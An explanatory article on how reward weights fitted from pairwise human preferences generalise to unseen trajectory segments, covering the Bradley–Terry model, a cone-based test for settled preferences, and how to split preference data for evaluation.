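# How reward weights learned from pairwise preferences generalise to unseen trajectory segments

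## What are reward weights, and how are they learned from pairwise comparisons?

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods in machine learning and robotics for working out what a person wants a machine to do. The person watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm uses a collection of such choices to fit a reward function, which gives each moment of behaviour a numerical score. In many versions the score is a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, and the weights in that sum are the reward weights. Reinforcement learning then trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, using the fitted function instead of one written by hand.

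Comparisons are easier for people than the alternatives. People often find it hard to demonstrate the behaviour they want, for instance with a robot arm that has many joints, or to say how much numerical reward a manoeuvre deserves (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*). However, a comparison between two options provides at most one bit of information (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, *APReL*, 2021), and a person will judge only a tiny share of what an agent could do. The weights are therefore useful to the extent that they also predict the person's choices between trajectory segments that were not used to fit them.

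### A car, three features and two segments

A simple example is a car on a three-lane road with one other vehicle nearby, a simplified form of the driving simulation that Sadigh and colleagues introduced and later studies reuse. The state at each time step is the position, heading and speed of both vehicles, and the action is a combination of steering and acceleration. The policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state, or gives each possible action a probability. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, usually of fixed length. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled learning from pairwise comparisons up to deep neural networks and showed people clips of one to two seconds. Some robotics studies instead compare whole trajectories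 of a few steps, but the mathematics below is the same.

A feature is a measured quantity of behaviour. The car has three, each with a value at every step:

- lane offset, the distance in metres between the car and the centre of its lane;
- speed shortfall, the number of metres per second by which the car falls below the speed limit;
- closeness, which is 1 when the other vehicle is within ten metres and 0 otherwise.

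*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues) scores collision avoidance as −exp[−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)], where Δx and Δy are the sideways and lengthwise gaps between the vehicles. The penalty fades smoothly as the vehicles move apart, and the coefficients 7 and 3 reflect the proportions of a car.

The reward at one step is the weighted sum of the features, written φ:

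r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃

Suppose a driver's weights are w = (−0.5, −0.2, −0.6). All three are negative because the driver dislikes all three quantities. Their relative sizes determine how the driver trades one quantity against another. Since 0.6 is three times 0.2, a step spent close to the other vehicle lowers the reward as much as a step driven 3 metres per second below the limit. Measuring lane offset in centimetres instead of metres would change its weight from −0.5 to −0.005 for the same driver, so the size of a weight alone does not show how much a feature matters.

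The reward of a segment is the sum of the rewards of its steps. Because w is the same at every step, it factors out of the sum, so the segment's reward is w multiplied by the summed features. Segments A and B, for example, have four steps each. In A the car stays in its lane, well behind the slower vehicle, and in B it overtakes.

| | Lane offset, summed | Speed shortfall, summed | Closeness, summed |
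|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 0.6 | 8 | 0 |
| Segment B | 2.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Feature difference ψ (A minus B) | −2.0 | 7 | −2 |

Segment A earns −1.9 and segment B earns −2.7. The last row gives the same gap directly, since w·ψ = 1.0 − 1.4 + 1.2 = 0.8. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) observe in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that ψ captures all the information a comparison gives about w. The model uses nothing else about the two clips. A swerve in the first step and an equal swerve in the last have the same summed features, so no choice of w can separate them. A designer who cares about the difference has to build it into the features, and Bıyık and colleagues' library allows this by letting users define features on a whole trajectory.

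### From a difference in reward to a choice

People do not always pick the option that they value more, and they waver most when the options are close. The usual way to express this is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in total reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w·ψ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·ψ))

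In the example, σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) ≈ 0.69, so the driver picks the cautious segment about seven times in ten. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

Doubling every weight leaves A ahead of B but raises the probability to σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83. The direction of w determines which segment the driver tends to prefer, and its length determines how consistently. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) likewise note in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature, the amount of randomness in the choice. Since w and any positive multiple of it rank all segments alike, Biyik and colleagues restrict w to a length of at most 1. *CRED* (2026), a method that designs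 both the questions and the environments in which they arise, uses the same restriction.

The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that people judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment, and ignore what could follow. Knox and colleagues favour a different account, in which people judge how far the segment departs from the best available decisions. The second is that the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even on an easy question. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

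### Three ways to obtain the weights

The most common method under the Bradley–Terry model is to find the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. This means minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of −log P(the answer that the person gave). With the weights above, the loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37 if the driver chose A and −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17 if the driver chose B. With a linear reward, this is ordinary logistic regression with ψ as the input and no intercept, and it returns a single weight vector.

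If some w agrees with every answer, scaling it up always lowers the loss. In the example, doubling the weights after the answer "A" lowers the loss from 0.37 to 0.18. The fit therefore needs either a limit on the size of w or a penalty on large values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) limits the size of w, using constrained maximum likelihood on summed feature differences. Christiano and colleagues used a penalty.

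A single vector gives no sign of how many other vectors would have done nearly as well. The Bayesian approach keeps track of them. It starts from a prior distribution over w, often uniform over all vectors of length at most 1, and after each answer multiplies the probability of every w by the probability that this w gave to the answer:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · p(w)

Suppose there are only two candidates, equally probable at first: the cautious w = (−0.5, −0.2, −0.6) and an impatient w′ = (−0.2, −0.4, −0.2). The probability of choosing A is 0.69 under the cautious weights, but only 0.12 under the impatient ones, for which w′·ψ = −2.0. If the driver chooses A, the probability of the cautious candidate rises to 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.12), about 85%, and that of the impatient one falls to 15%. With a continuum of candidates the calculation is no longer this simple, so Biyik and colleagues draw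 1,000 sample vectors from the distribution with a random-walk algorithm. They report the mean of the distribution as their estimate. The spread shows what is still uncertain about the weights, which helps with active query selection, the practice of choosing the next comparison for the information its answer is expected to provide.

A third method assumes that every answer reflects the true order of the rewards, with no noise. "A preferred to B" is then a linear inequality that w must satisfy, and finding weights that satisfy many such inequalities at once is a linear program, a standard problem with fast solvers. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) requires w·ψ ≥ ε for each answer in favour of the first option, where ε is a small tolerance, and w·ψ = 0 for each tie. It also caps the sum of the absolute weights. In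 the example, the condition is −2w₁ + 7w₂ − 2w₃ ≥ ε. The cautious weights give 0.8 and satisfy it. The impatient weights give −2.0, so this method discards them, whereas the Bayesian update left them with a probability of 15%.

The inequalities define a feasible set of weights. A solver returns one member of this set, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that others may exist and may behave quite differently. For example, both (−0.7, −0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, −0.7) agree with the driver's choice of A. In a new pair, one segment might have 2 metres less lane offset and two more close steps than the other. The weights that stress lane-keeping score it 1.2 higher than the other segment, while the weights that stress distance from other vehicles score it 1.2 lower.

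The method can fail when answers conflict. If the driver chooses A on Monday and B on Tuesday, no w meets both inequalities with a positive ε, and with ε = 0 the fit may set every weight to zero, which gives no ranking. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add slack in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, so a reward stays in the set as long as it contradicts no answer by more than a chosen amount. Their approach assumes no particular model of human choice. In a simulation with ten states and two actions, the error of the linear program fell faster with more data than that of a maximum-likelihood method built on the Bradley–Terry model. However, the simulated answers came from a greedy rule, which suits the linear program and violates the Bradley–Terry model, so the comparison reflects the effect of a wrong noise model more than the merit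 of either method. Human answers do contain noise, so there is a stronger case for using cross-entropy or a Bayesian update with them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose the noiseless version mainly for answers that a large language model supplies.

### When nobody supplies the features

The linear reward requires someone to list the right features. For a video game seen as raw images, there is no obvious list. Christiano and colleagues instead used a neural network that takes the current observation and action (in their Atari experiments, the last four observations) and outputs a reward directly. The sum over the segment, the Bradley–Terry probability and the cross-entropy loss are unchanged.

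The "weights" of a network are its internal parameters, and here none of them sets how much a metre of lane offset changes the reward. Two networks with different parameters can compute the same reward, so only the rewards they give to segments can show whether two fits agree. Comparisons don't fully determine these rewards either, because adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no comparison when the segments are of equal length. Christiano and colleagues removed this ambiguity by rescaling the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread.

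Katz and colleagues kept four hand-made driving features and added a fifth, the output of a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The reward was still a weighted sum, but the fifth weight had a less stable meaning than the other four because the feature it multiplied changed whenever training altered the network. They therefore readjusted the linear weights every 20 passes through the data.

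### Reward weights and time-step importance weights

The literature also uses "importance weights" to mean weights on time steps rather than features. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that people remember striking moments. For example, a driver who watches segment B may judge it almost entirely by the instant when the two vehicles are closest. The paper's model multiplies each step's reward by an importance weight that depends on the whole segment, then sums the results to score the segment. The standard model is the special case in which every importance weight equals 1 and the reward depends only on the current state and action. Below, w and "reward weights" always refer to weights on features.

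### What counts as an unseen segment

Learned weights generalise to a pair of segments outside the training data if the sign of w·ψ for that pair matches the person's choice. Under a stricter standard, σ(w·ψ) must also match how often the person would choose each segment.

Such transfer is possible because segments share features. Every comparison of two drives, whatever the traffic, gives information about the same three weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that if the true reward is a linear combination of the given properties, a relatively small number of comparisons can in principle be enough to generalise to all trajectories. If the reward instead has a separate entry for each combination of state and action, a comparison gives no information about combinations that neither segment contained. Shared features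 help only if they include what the person cares about, and some unseen segments are much harder to generalise to than others.

Reward weights can be tested on new pairs of familiar segments. For example, a driver has compared A with B and B with C, and the weights must predict the choice between A and C. The feature difference between A and C is the sum of the differences for the two earlier pairs. If the driver preferred A to B and B to C, any w that fits both answers ranks A above C, so a correct prediction is only weak evidence of generalisation beyond those three segments. The value-systems study proves a result of this type for trajectories connected by a chain of comparisons, and notes that the result does not extend to trajectories outside the training set.

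New segments may come from the same source as the old ones, such as further runs of the same policy on the same road. This is the usual setting for statistical guarantees. For their linear program, Kim and colleagues bound the probability that the learned reward contradicts a new answer by at least the permitted slack. With 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the bound is about 4%. When the slack is positive, a reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the bound, because it never contradicts an answer by a positive amount, even though it predicts nothing.

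**Segments from a new policy.** Suppose the car now trains on the learned reward. It may settle 10.5 metres behind the other vehicle at full speed, just outside the range of the closeness feature. The learned weights give this behaviour a high reward, but the driver may find it alarming, and none of the training clips showed anything like it. Policy changes are routine in practice. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the common procedure as a loop in which the current policy, random at first, supplies segments, a person or a simulated judge compares them, the algorithm refits the reward, and the policy then trains on the result. Each round of training can therefore produce driving that nobody has yet compared. New surroundings can have a similar effect, and Sadigh and colleagues warned that the learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories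 used in training.

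## When does a set of comparisons settle the preference on an unseen pair?

A person's earlier answers determine their preference on some unseen pairs, even if the exact weights w are unknown. If the reward is linear and the answers contain no noise, an exact test identifies these pairs. The same geometry also shows which properties of w cannot be learned from any number of comparisons.

### How answers narrow down the weights

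Suppose the car has two features, speed and lane-keeping, and higher values are better for both. The driver chooses a segment that is one unit better on speed and one unit worse on lane-keeping than the rejected one. The feature difference, chosen minus rejected, is ψ₁ = (1, −1). If the answer is noiseless, then w·ψ₁ ≥ 0, so w₁ ≥ w₂, which means speed matters to this driver at least as much as lane-keeping.

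On a plot of w₁ against w₂, the weights with w·ψ₁ = 0 form a line through the origin, at a right angle to ψ₁. The answer rules out the weights on one side of this line and leaves those on the other, which form a half-space. With three features the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write a noiseless answer as the sign of w·ψ, so it shows which side w is on but not how far w is from the line.

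In another comparison the driver chooses a segment that is one unit worse on speed and three units better on lane-keeping. Here ψ₂ = (−1, 3), which requires w₁ ≤ 3w₂. The two answers together require the ratio w₁/w₂ to lie between 1 and 3. The consistent weights fill a wedge with its point at the origin and its edges along (1, 1) and (3, 1). This wedge is a cone, meaning that if it contains some w, it also contains every positive multiple of w. Each further answer either cuts a piece off the cone or leaves it unchanged.

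### The test for an unseen pair

The answers settle an unseen pair if every w in the cone ranks its two segments the same way. This happens exactly when the pair's feature difference ψ, or its negative −ψ, is a combination of the training differences with no negative multiples:

ψ = λ₁ψ₁ + λ₂ψ₂ + … + λₙψₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

One half of the proof follows from multiplying both sides of ψ = λ₁ψ₁ + … + λₙψₙ by any consistent w. This gives w·ψ = λ₁(w·ψ₁) + … + λₙ(w·ψₙ), where no term on the right is negative, so w·ψ is not negative either. For example, (1, −0.5) equals 1.25 times (1, −1) plus 0.25 times (−1, 3). Anyone who gave the two answers above must therefore accept losing half a unit of lane-keeping to gain one unit of speed.

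The other half is Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities. If ψ is not a non-negative combination of the training differences, the lemma guarantees a w that agrees with every training answer and still gives w·ψ < 0. One such w is p − ψ, where p is the non-negative combination nearest to ψ. Because p is the nearest point, w is at a right angle to p and w·ψᵢ ≥ 0 for every training difference ψᵢ. Therefore w·ψ = w·p − w·w = −|w|², which is negative.

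For the pair (1, −2), for example, the nearest point is (1.5, −1.5), so w = (0.5, 0.5). These weights fit both answers, although they make the first a tie, and they score the pair at −0.5. The weights (3, 1) also fit both answers but score the pair at +1. Drivers with a ratio below 2 would reject the faster segment and those with a ratio above 2 would choose it, so the training answers do not settle the preference on this pair.

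| Unseen ψ | Multiple of (1, −1) | Multiple of (−1, 3) | Score with w = (1, 1) | Score with w = (3, 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | settled, faster segment preferred |
| (1, −2) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | not settled |
| (1, −4) | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3 | −1 | settled, slower segment preferred |

Ha and Haddawy (2013) prove the criterion for choices between decision outcomes in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*. Their algorithm returns one of three results: the first option is better, the second is better, or the relation is undetermined. It checks the new pair only against the edges of the weight cone, as in the score columns of the table. Finding those edges takes a lot of computation when there are many features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead use linear programs to find the smallest and largest values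 of w·ψ over all feasible weights. With weights scaled to add up to 1, the range is 0.25 to 0.625 for the pair (1, −0.5) and −0.5 to 0.25 for (1, −2). If the range crosses zero, the preference is undetermined, and their method prioritises such pairs when selecting the next query.

In the two-feature example, the weight cone is about 27 degrees wide, and the differences that the two answers leave unsettled occupy two wedges, each of that same width. If unseen differences pointed in all directions equally often, the two answers would settle about 85% of them. With three features, two answers would leave almost every unseen pair open, because combinations of two training differences all lie in one plane.

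The test also identifies redundant training comparisons. If one training difference is a non-negative combination of the others, they already imply its answer. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) used this to build short exams that check whether a robot shares a person's preferences. They simulated a person's answers in the driving environment of Sadigh and colleagues, kept comparisons with a large enough estimated gap in reward, and removed those implied by the rest. One exam classified every test reward correctly with only six of the original 100 comparisons. In a small grid world with a goal, ordinary cells and water, two comparisons were enough to verify any robot that acts optimally for some linear reward. One established that reaching the goal is better than crossing more ordinary cells, and the other that ordinary cells are better than water. A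 pilot exam built from real human preferences reached only 72% accuracy.

Errors in the answers can make the test's result wrong. Suppose the driver's true weights are (4, 1). The segment chosen in the second comparison was then worse by 1 unit of reward, but the Bradley–Terry model still gives a 27% chance of that choice. With this error, the test classes (1, −3.5) as settled in favour of the slower segment, although the faster one is better by 0.5 under the true weights. With human answers, we therefore have to bound the probability of error instead of claiming certainty.

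### Features that never varied

Suppose the car has a third feature, its clearance from other vehicles, but the road was empty in every training clip. The training differences become (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 3, 0), so the answers don't constrain w₃. Every combination of these differences has a zero in third place, so no pair that differs in clearance can pass the test. Even the small clearance difference in (1, −0.5, −0.1) leaves the preference unsettled, since the weights (1, 1, 6) fit both answers and give the pair a score of −0.1.

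Limiting the length of w does not help, because the first two weights can shrink until w₃ dominates them, but knowing the sign of w₃ settles some pairs. If we know the driver doesn't dislike clearance, we can add (0, 0, 1) to the training differences as if it came from another comparison. This settles the pair (1, −0.5, 2), because extra clearance can only favour the faster segment, but it leaves (1, −0.5, −2) unsettled.

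Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, use Farkas' lemma with sign information of this type. Their model is less restrictive than a linear reward because each criterion, such as the size or cost of an office, has its own utility curve, which must rise but need not be straight. The training answers don't limit how much the curve rises beyond the range of values they cover. If an option is worse on some criterion and its value or its rival's lies beyond that range on the relevant side, the loss could be arbitrarily large, and no advantage on other criteria can guarantee that the option wins.

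A linear reward avoids this problem by assuming that the third metre away from the lane centre lowers the reward as much as the first, so training clips with small offsets can settle a pair with large ones. If a driver's dislike grows faster than the offset, the test will produce confident but wrong answers, and clips with small offsets may not reveal the error.

### Scale and noise

Noiseless answers never determine the length of w, but the ranking of segments does not depend on it. An unknown ratio between two rewards can change the ranking, as an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky one has equal chances of a win and a loss, and the loss earns −10. Noiseless answers rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the win is worth 1 or 1,000. The risky action is better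 on average only if the win is worth more than 10, so these answers cannot show which action is better. With wins and losses as the two features, the training differences are (1, 0) and (0, −1). The average outcome of the risky action minus the safe one is (0.5, 0.5), which fails the test because it would need a negative multiple of (0, −1).

If the form of the noise in the driver's choices is known, choice frequencies can supply the missing information. Suppose the driver faces both earlier comparisons many times and picks the segment listed as chosen in 82% of trials for (1, −1) and in 62% for (−1, 3). Under the Bradley–Terry model, these frequencies correspond to w·ψ₁ ≈ 1.5 and w·ψ₂ ≈ 0.5. The open pair (1, −2) equals 0.5ψ₁ − 0.5ψ₂, so its score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the driver should choose the faster segment about 62% of the time. The negative multiple is not a problem here because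 the frequencies give the size of each score as well as its sign.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the general result that comparisons with this type of noise determine the reward more closely than noiseless ones do. They stress that the result depends on infinite data and on the exact shape of the noise. It also depends on comparing segments of different lengths, since adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length.

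*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) multiplies the difference in total reward by a factor β, which represents the person's consistency and which the formula used so far fixes at 1. Scaling w has the same effect on the choice frequencies as scaling β, so even exact frequencies cannot separate the length of w from the person's consistency. If people judge the new pairs more or less consistently than the training pairs, the predicted frequencies will be wrong even when the preferred segment in every pair is predicted correctly.

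### Features that always move together

Suppose the third feature is smooth steering instead of clearance, and in the training clips the car left its lane only by swerving. Lane-keeping and smoothness then change by the same amount in every comparison, which gives the differences (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 3, 3). Both answers depend on w₂ and w₃ only through their sum. The driver may care about the lane, the swerving or some mixture, and which of these is true could not be determined even from exact choice frequencies.

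For many new pairs, it does not matter how w₂ + w₃ is divided between the two weights. The difference (1, −0.5, −0.5) is still a combination of the training differences, with the same multiples as before, 1.25 and 0.25. The division matters when the second and third features differ by different amounts between the two clips. Suppose the car drifts gently over the lane marking in one new clip and stays in its lane with jerky corrections in another. The second clip minus the first gives (0, 1, −1), so the score is w₂ − w₃, and the training answers contain no information about that quantity. A new policy can easily produce such clips.

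The fitting method still returns a prediction, but it comes from the method's prior or its regulariser, the penalty or limit that keeps the weights small. A penalty on the squared weights divides the sum equally between the two features and predicts a tie. A limit on the sum of absolute weights doesn't distinguish between divisions in which both weights are positive, so the result can depend on the solver. If someone records smoothness in units a hundred times finer, a squared penalty gives smoothness almost all the credit, because a tiny weight on the larger numbers has the same effect and adds little to the penalty. With the same comparisons from the driver, the prediction then changes from a tie to a clear preference for the gentle drift.

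Similar choices decide pairs that are open for lack of answers. For (1, −2) in the two-feature example, a uniform prior over weight vectors of limited length, restricted to the cone, gives a probability of about 69% that the slower segment is preferred. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the known result that, if some weights fit every answer, gradient descent on logistic regression without a penalty turns w towards the shortest vector that gives every training comparison a score of at least 1. In the example that vector is (2, 1), which makes the new pair a tie. Replacing the training difference (1, −1) with (2, −2) leaves the cone unchanged but moves the solution to (1.25, 0.75), which scores the slower segment higher.

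### Why neural networks have no such test

A network flexible enough to give any reward to any step is equivalent to a linear reward with a separate feature for every possible step. By the criterion, the comparisons then settle only pairs that recombine steps from the training segments, and the answers do not constrain the reward of any other step. In practice, a trained network still makes systematic predictions about new steps, but these depend on its architecture and training procedure as well as on the answers.

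In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, behave outside the range of their training data. They trained the networks on numerical targets rather than comparisons, so the results apply to learned rewards only by analogy. Outside the training range, the predictions quickly became linear along any direction from the origin, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The same problem could arise with a collision penalty that fades as vehicles move apart. A network trained only on narrow gaps might continue the slope and keep increasing the reward as the distance grows.

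Even when the true function is linear, networks need more varied data than a linear model does. Training inputs that vary independently in every feature are enough for a linear model with numerical targets. Xu and colleagues prove that a wide two-layer ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere if the training data cover all directions from the origin. When they held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors outside the training range were much larger. They link this to spurious correlations, where some combinations of features are missing from the data, as when every photograph of a camel shows a desert.

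Networks with other units behave differently. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, networks of tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, could continue a tanh function but not other functions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against assuming that the ReLU theorem extends to smooth units. In the paper's measurements, the output of a network of GELU units, a common smooth alternative, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other.

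Razin and colleagues isolated the effect of design in reward models for text by training two types from the same language models, with the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry loss. An explicit reward model computes a weighted sum of the language model's internal features. An implicit one uses the change, since the start of training, in the probability that the language model gives to a response. The training data favoured responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the implicit models' dependence on specific words, which means that raising the reward of one phrasing can lower that of another.

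If the internal features are frozen, the explicit model's reward is linear in those features, and the cone test applies to their differences. Training usually changes the features too, and then the guarantee no longer holds. When models trained on general chat were tested on judging mathematics and code, the implicit ones did as well as the explicit ones or better, so the explicit design was not better everywhere.

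## How should preference data be divided into training and test sets?

The cone test assumes noiseless answers. With human answers, researchers usually check generalisation through held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons left out of training that the learned reward predicts correctly. What this score measures depends on how much the test comparisons share with the training comparisons. A random tenth of a driver's comparisons may include clips that the algorithm has already used several times in training, while clips from another road may all be new.

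| Unit of the split | What test pairs may still share with training | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Both segments | The weights fill in missing comparisons among familiar segments |
| Segment | The same runs, sometimes the same steps | The weights predict choices on other stretches of the recorded runs |
| Trajectory | Policy, environment and person | The weights predict choices on new runs from the same source |
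| Person | Segments and environment | The method works for people who took no part in the original training |
| Environment | Person and often policy | The weights carry over to new roads, scenes or traffic |

A study can combine these splits, for example by testing the weights on new people's preferences about new trajectories. A split by trajectory does not test how the weights generalise to a new policy if every policy contributes runs to both sets. For that, researchers must hold out all the runs of at least one policy.

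Preference data should be divided by whatever unit will be new when someone uses the weights. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) applies this principle to models that predict the motion of small drones. Because the models are meant for new flights, the paper examines whether scores change when short windows of flight data from one recording appear in both the training and test sets. It does not reject every random split of windows.

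### Many pairs from few trajectories

N trajectories form N(N−1)/2 pairs. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards for simulated tasks such as feeding a patient with a robot arm. Their training sets had 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, which are all the possible pairs from 40, 120 and 324 trajectories. The largest set has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but only about eight times as many trajectories.

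Without noise or ties, all these comparisons together give a ranking. For 40 trajectories, the 39 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 741. If someone held out a random fifth of the 780 pairs as a test set, the answers for about 92% of the test pairs would each follow from two training comparisons that share a trajectory, as with segments A, B and C earlier. A lookup table with one score per trajectory and no features could get these pairs right, but it could not rank a forty-first trajectory.

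Tien and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on all 1,770 pairs of 60 separate trajectories and using further trajectories for validation. They produced the trajectories by replacing some proportion of an expert policy's actions, from none to all, with random ones. Their test therefore measures how well rewards generalise to new trajectories produced in the same way, but rewards that passed it could still train bad policies.

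### Leakage from a random split by pair

Leakage means that information from the test set, which would be unavailable in real use, has entered the training. It can occur even when the comparisons cover only a small share of the possible pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 segments and 400 training comparisons, each between two segments chosen at random. A given segment has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being in any one comparison, so the probability that it appears in training at least once is

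1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

If 55% of segments have appeared in training, both segments have been seen in about 30% of random test pairs (0.55²), exactly one in about 50%, and neither in about 20%. With 1,000 training comparisons, the share of test pairs with two new segments would be only about 2%.

Biologists have the same problem when they predict which proteins or drugs interact. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses Park and Marcotte's scheme of reporting separate results for test pairs with both, one or neither member in the training set. The same breakdown would work for pairs of segments, and it requires no new data if the existing data include segment identifiers.

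A model can score well on familiar segments without learning what the person cares about. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, compared advanced models with baselines that only counted how often each drug or protein had a positive link in the data. The baselines did about as well on conventional tests, even when they counted only protein links. They scored close to chance on test sets where each item had equal numbers of positive and negative links.

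The equivalent shortcut for preferences is a segment's win rate. A large neural network could memorise that a certain segment usually wins, but a linear reward with three features can memorise little about 1,000 segments. An easy check for the shortcut is to predict the winner of each test pair from the two segments' win rates in training. If this works as well as the learned reward, the test result is no evidence that the reward would work on new segments. The balancing used by Ahmadian and colleagues is harder to copy, because the best segment in a set wins every noiseless comparison, so no choice of test pairs can balance its wins and losses.

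Separating the segments removes this shortcut but can waste data. If someone collects 400 random comparisons and then assigns 80% of the segments to training, about 256 comparisons will have both segments in the training part and 16 will have both in the test part. The other 128 have one segment in each part, so neither set can use them. Dividing the segments before collecting comparisons, and then comparing only segments from the same part, avoids this loss.

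### Segments from the same run

Different segments can contain the same steps. *Preference Comparisons*, a guide to part of the imitation software library, describes segments of 100 steps by default. The library samples them with replacement, so they can overlap. Two random 100-step segments from a 1,000-step run have about a 21% chance of overlapping. If ten training segments come from that run, another random segment has about a 90% chance of overlapping at least one of them.

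Segments without shared steps can also be very similar, since the same car may follow the same lorry for the whole run. *Refnd* (2026) reports a comparable problem with peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. After a random split, models predicted a test peptide's potency much better if the training set contained a closely related one. A driving study could likewise group test segments by how far their summed features are from those of the nearest training segment. Any drop in accuracy as this distance grows would indicate how far the weights can be trusted.

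*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for robots partly on pairs made by playing a section of a successful video backwards. When pairs are made by altering clips like this, the data has to be split first, so that each altered clip stays on the same side of the split as its original.

Some shortcuts remain even when the data is split by trajectory. If bad runs end early, a reward based on length can distinguish them in both the training and test sets. By default, the imitation library raises an error when trajectories differ in length, because when a run ends can reveal information about the reward. Liang and colleagues reduce every clip to eight frames for a similar reason.

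### New people and new environments

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between predicting known people's preferences on new material and predicting the preferences of people outside the training group. In a linear reward, the features can be shared but the weights are personal, so it can't be expected to predict a new person's choices without any of their answers. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure for text. It learns a small set of reward functions from many people, freezes them, and then fits only a new person's weights on those functions from a few comparisons. A test of this method has to hold out some people, then divide each one's comparisons between fitting the weights and testing the predictions.

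Two further studies of language-model preferences reserve some people as new users. In one dataset used by *One Adapts to Any* (2026), 20 of the 40 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts are reserved in this way. The method trains on 100 or 150 pairs from each known user and adapts to each new user with 50 pairs. *CoPL* (2025) tests each known user on 10 pairs. It also has 100 new users, each with 8 or 16 pairs for adaptation and 50 for testing. These new users are spread evenly over the preference groups in the data, so the split tests generalisation to new people more than to new kinds of preference.

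For robots, Liang and colleagues built one evaluation set that resembles the training data and another from six new scenes at three institutions. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) used separate trajectories for training, validation and testing in their trajectory-preference experiments, but all three sets covered the same ten simulated tasks. The accuracy they report therefore applies to new attempts at familiar tasks.

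Other studies test the policies trained with the learned reward. *PrefMoE* (2026), for example, trains its reward models on a fixed set of human comparisons, then measures the returns and success rates of the resulting policies. These metrics matter for the end use, but they do not measure how often the reward predicts a person's choice on a new pair.

### Why actively chosen queries make a poor test set

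Active query selection tends to choose pairs on which the remaining candidate weights disagree. In the earlier two-feature example, it might choose the difference (1, −2), for which the best guess had only a 69% chance of being right, but the two training answers already determined the preference for about 85% of differences in random directions. Testing on the next active queries would therefore understate the weights' accuracy on ordinary pairs.

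When a random part of an active sequence is held out, the held-out answers also influence the training data. For example, a held-out answer to query 20 affects the choice of queries 21 to 100.

Active queries may also look nothing like the behaviour that the reward will later be used to score. Katz and colleagues give an example of a query chosen to maximise expected information, in which one clip shows the car repeatedly crashing into the other vehicle and the other shows it leaving the road and driving backwards. They instead showed participants only trajectories that are optimal for some plausible weights. Participants still got different queries, since each answer affected the next one, and this makes scores hard to compare between people.

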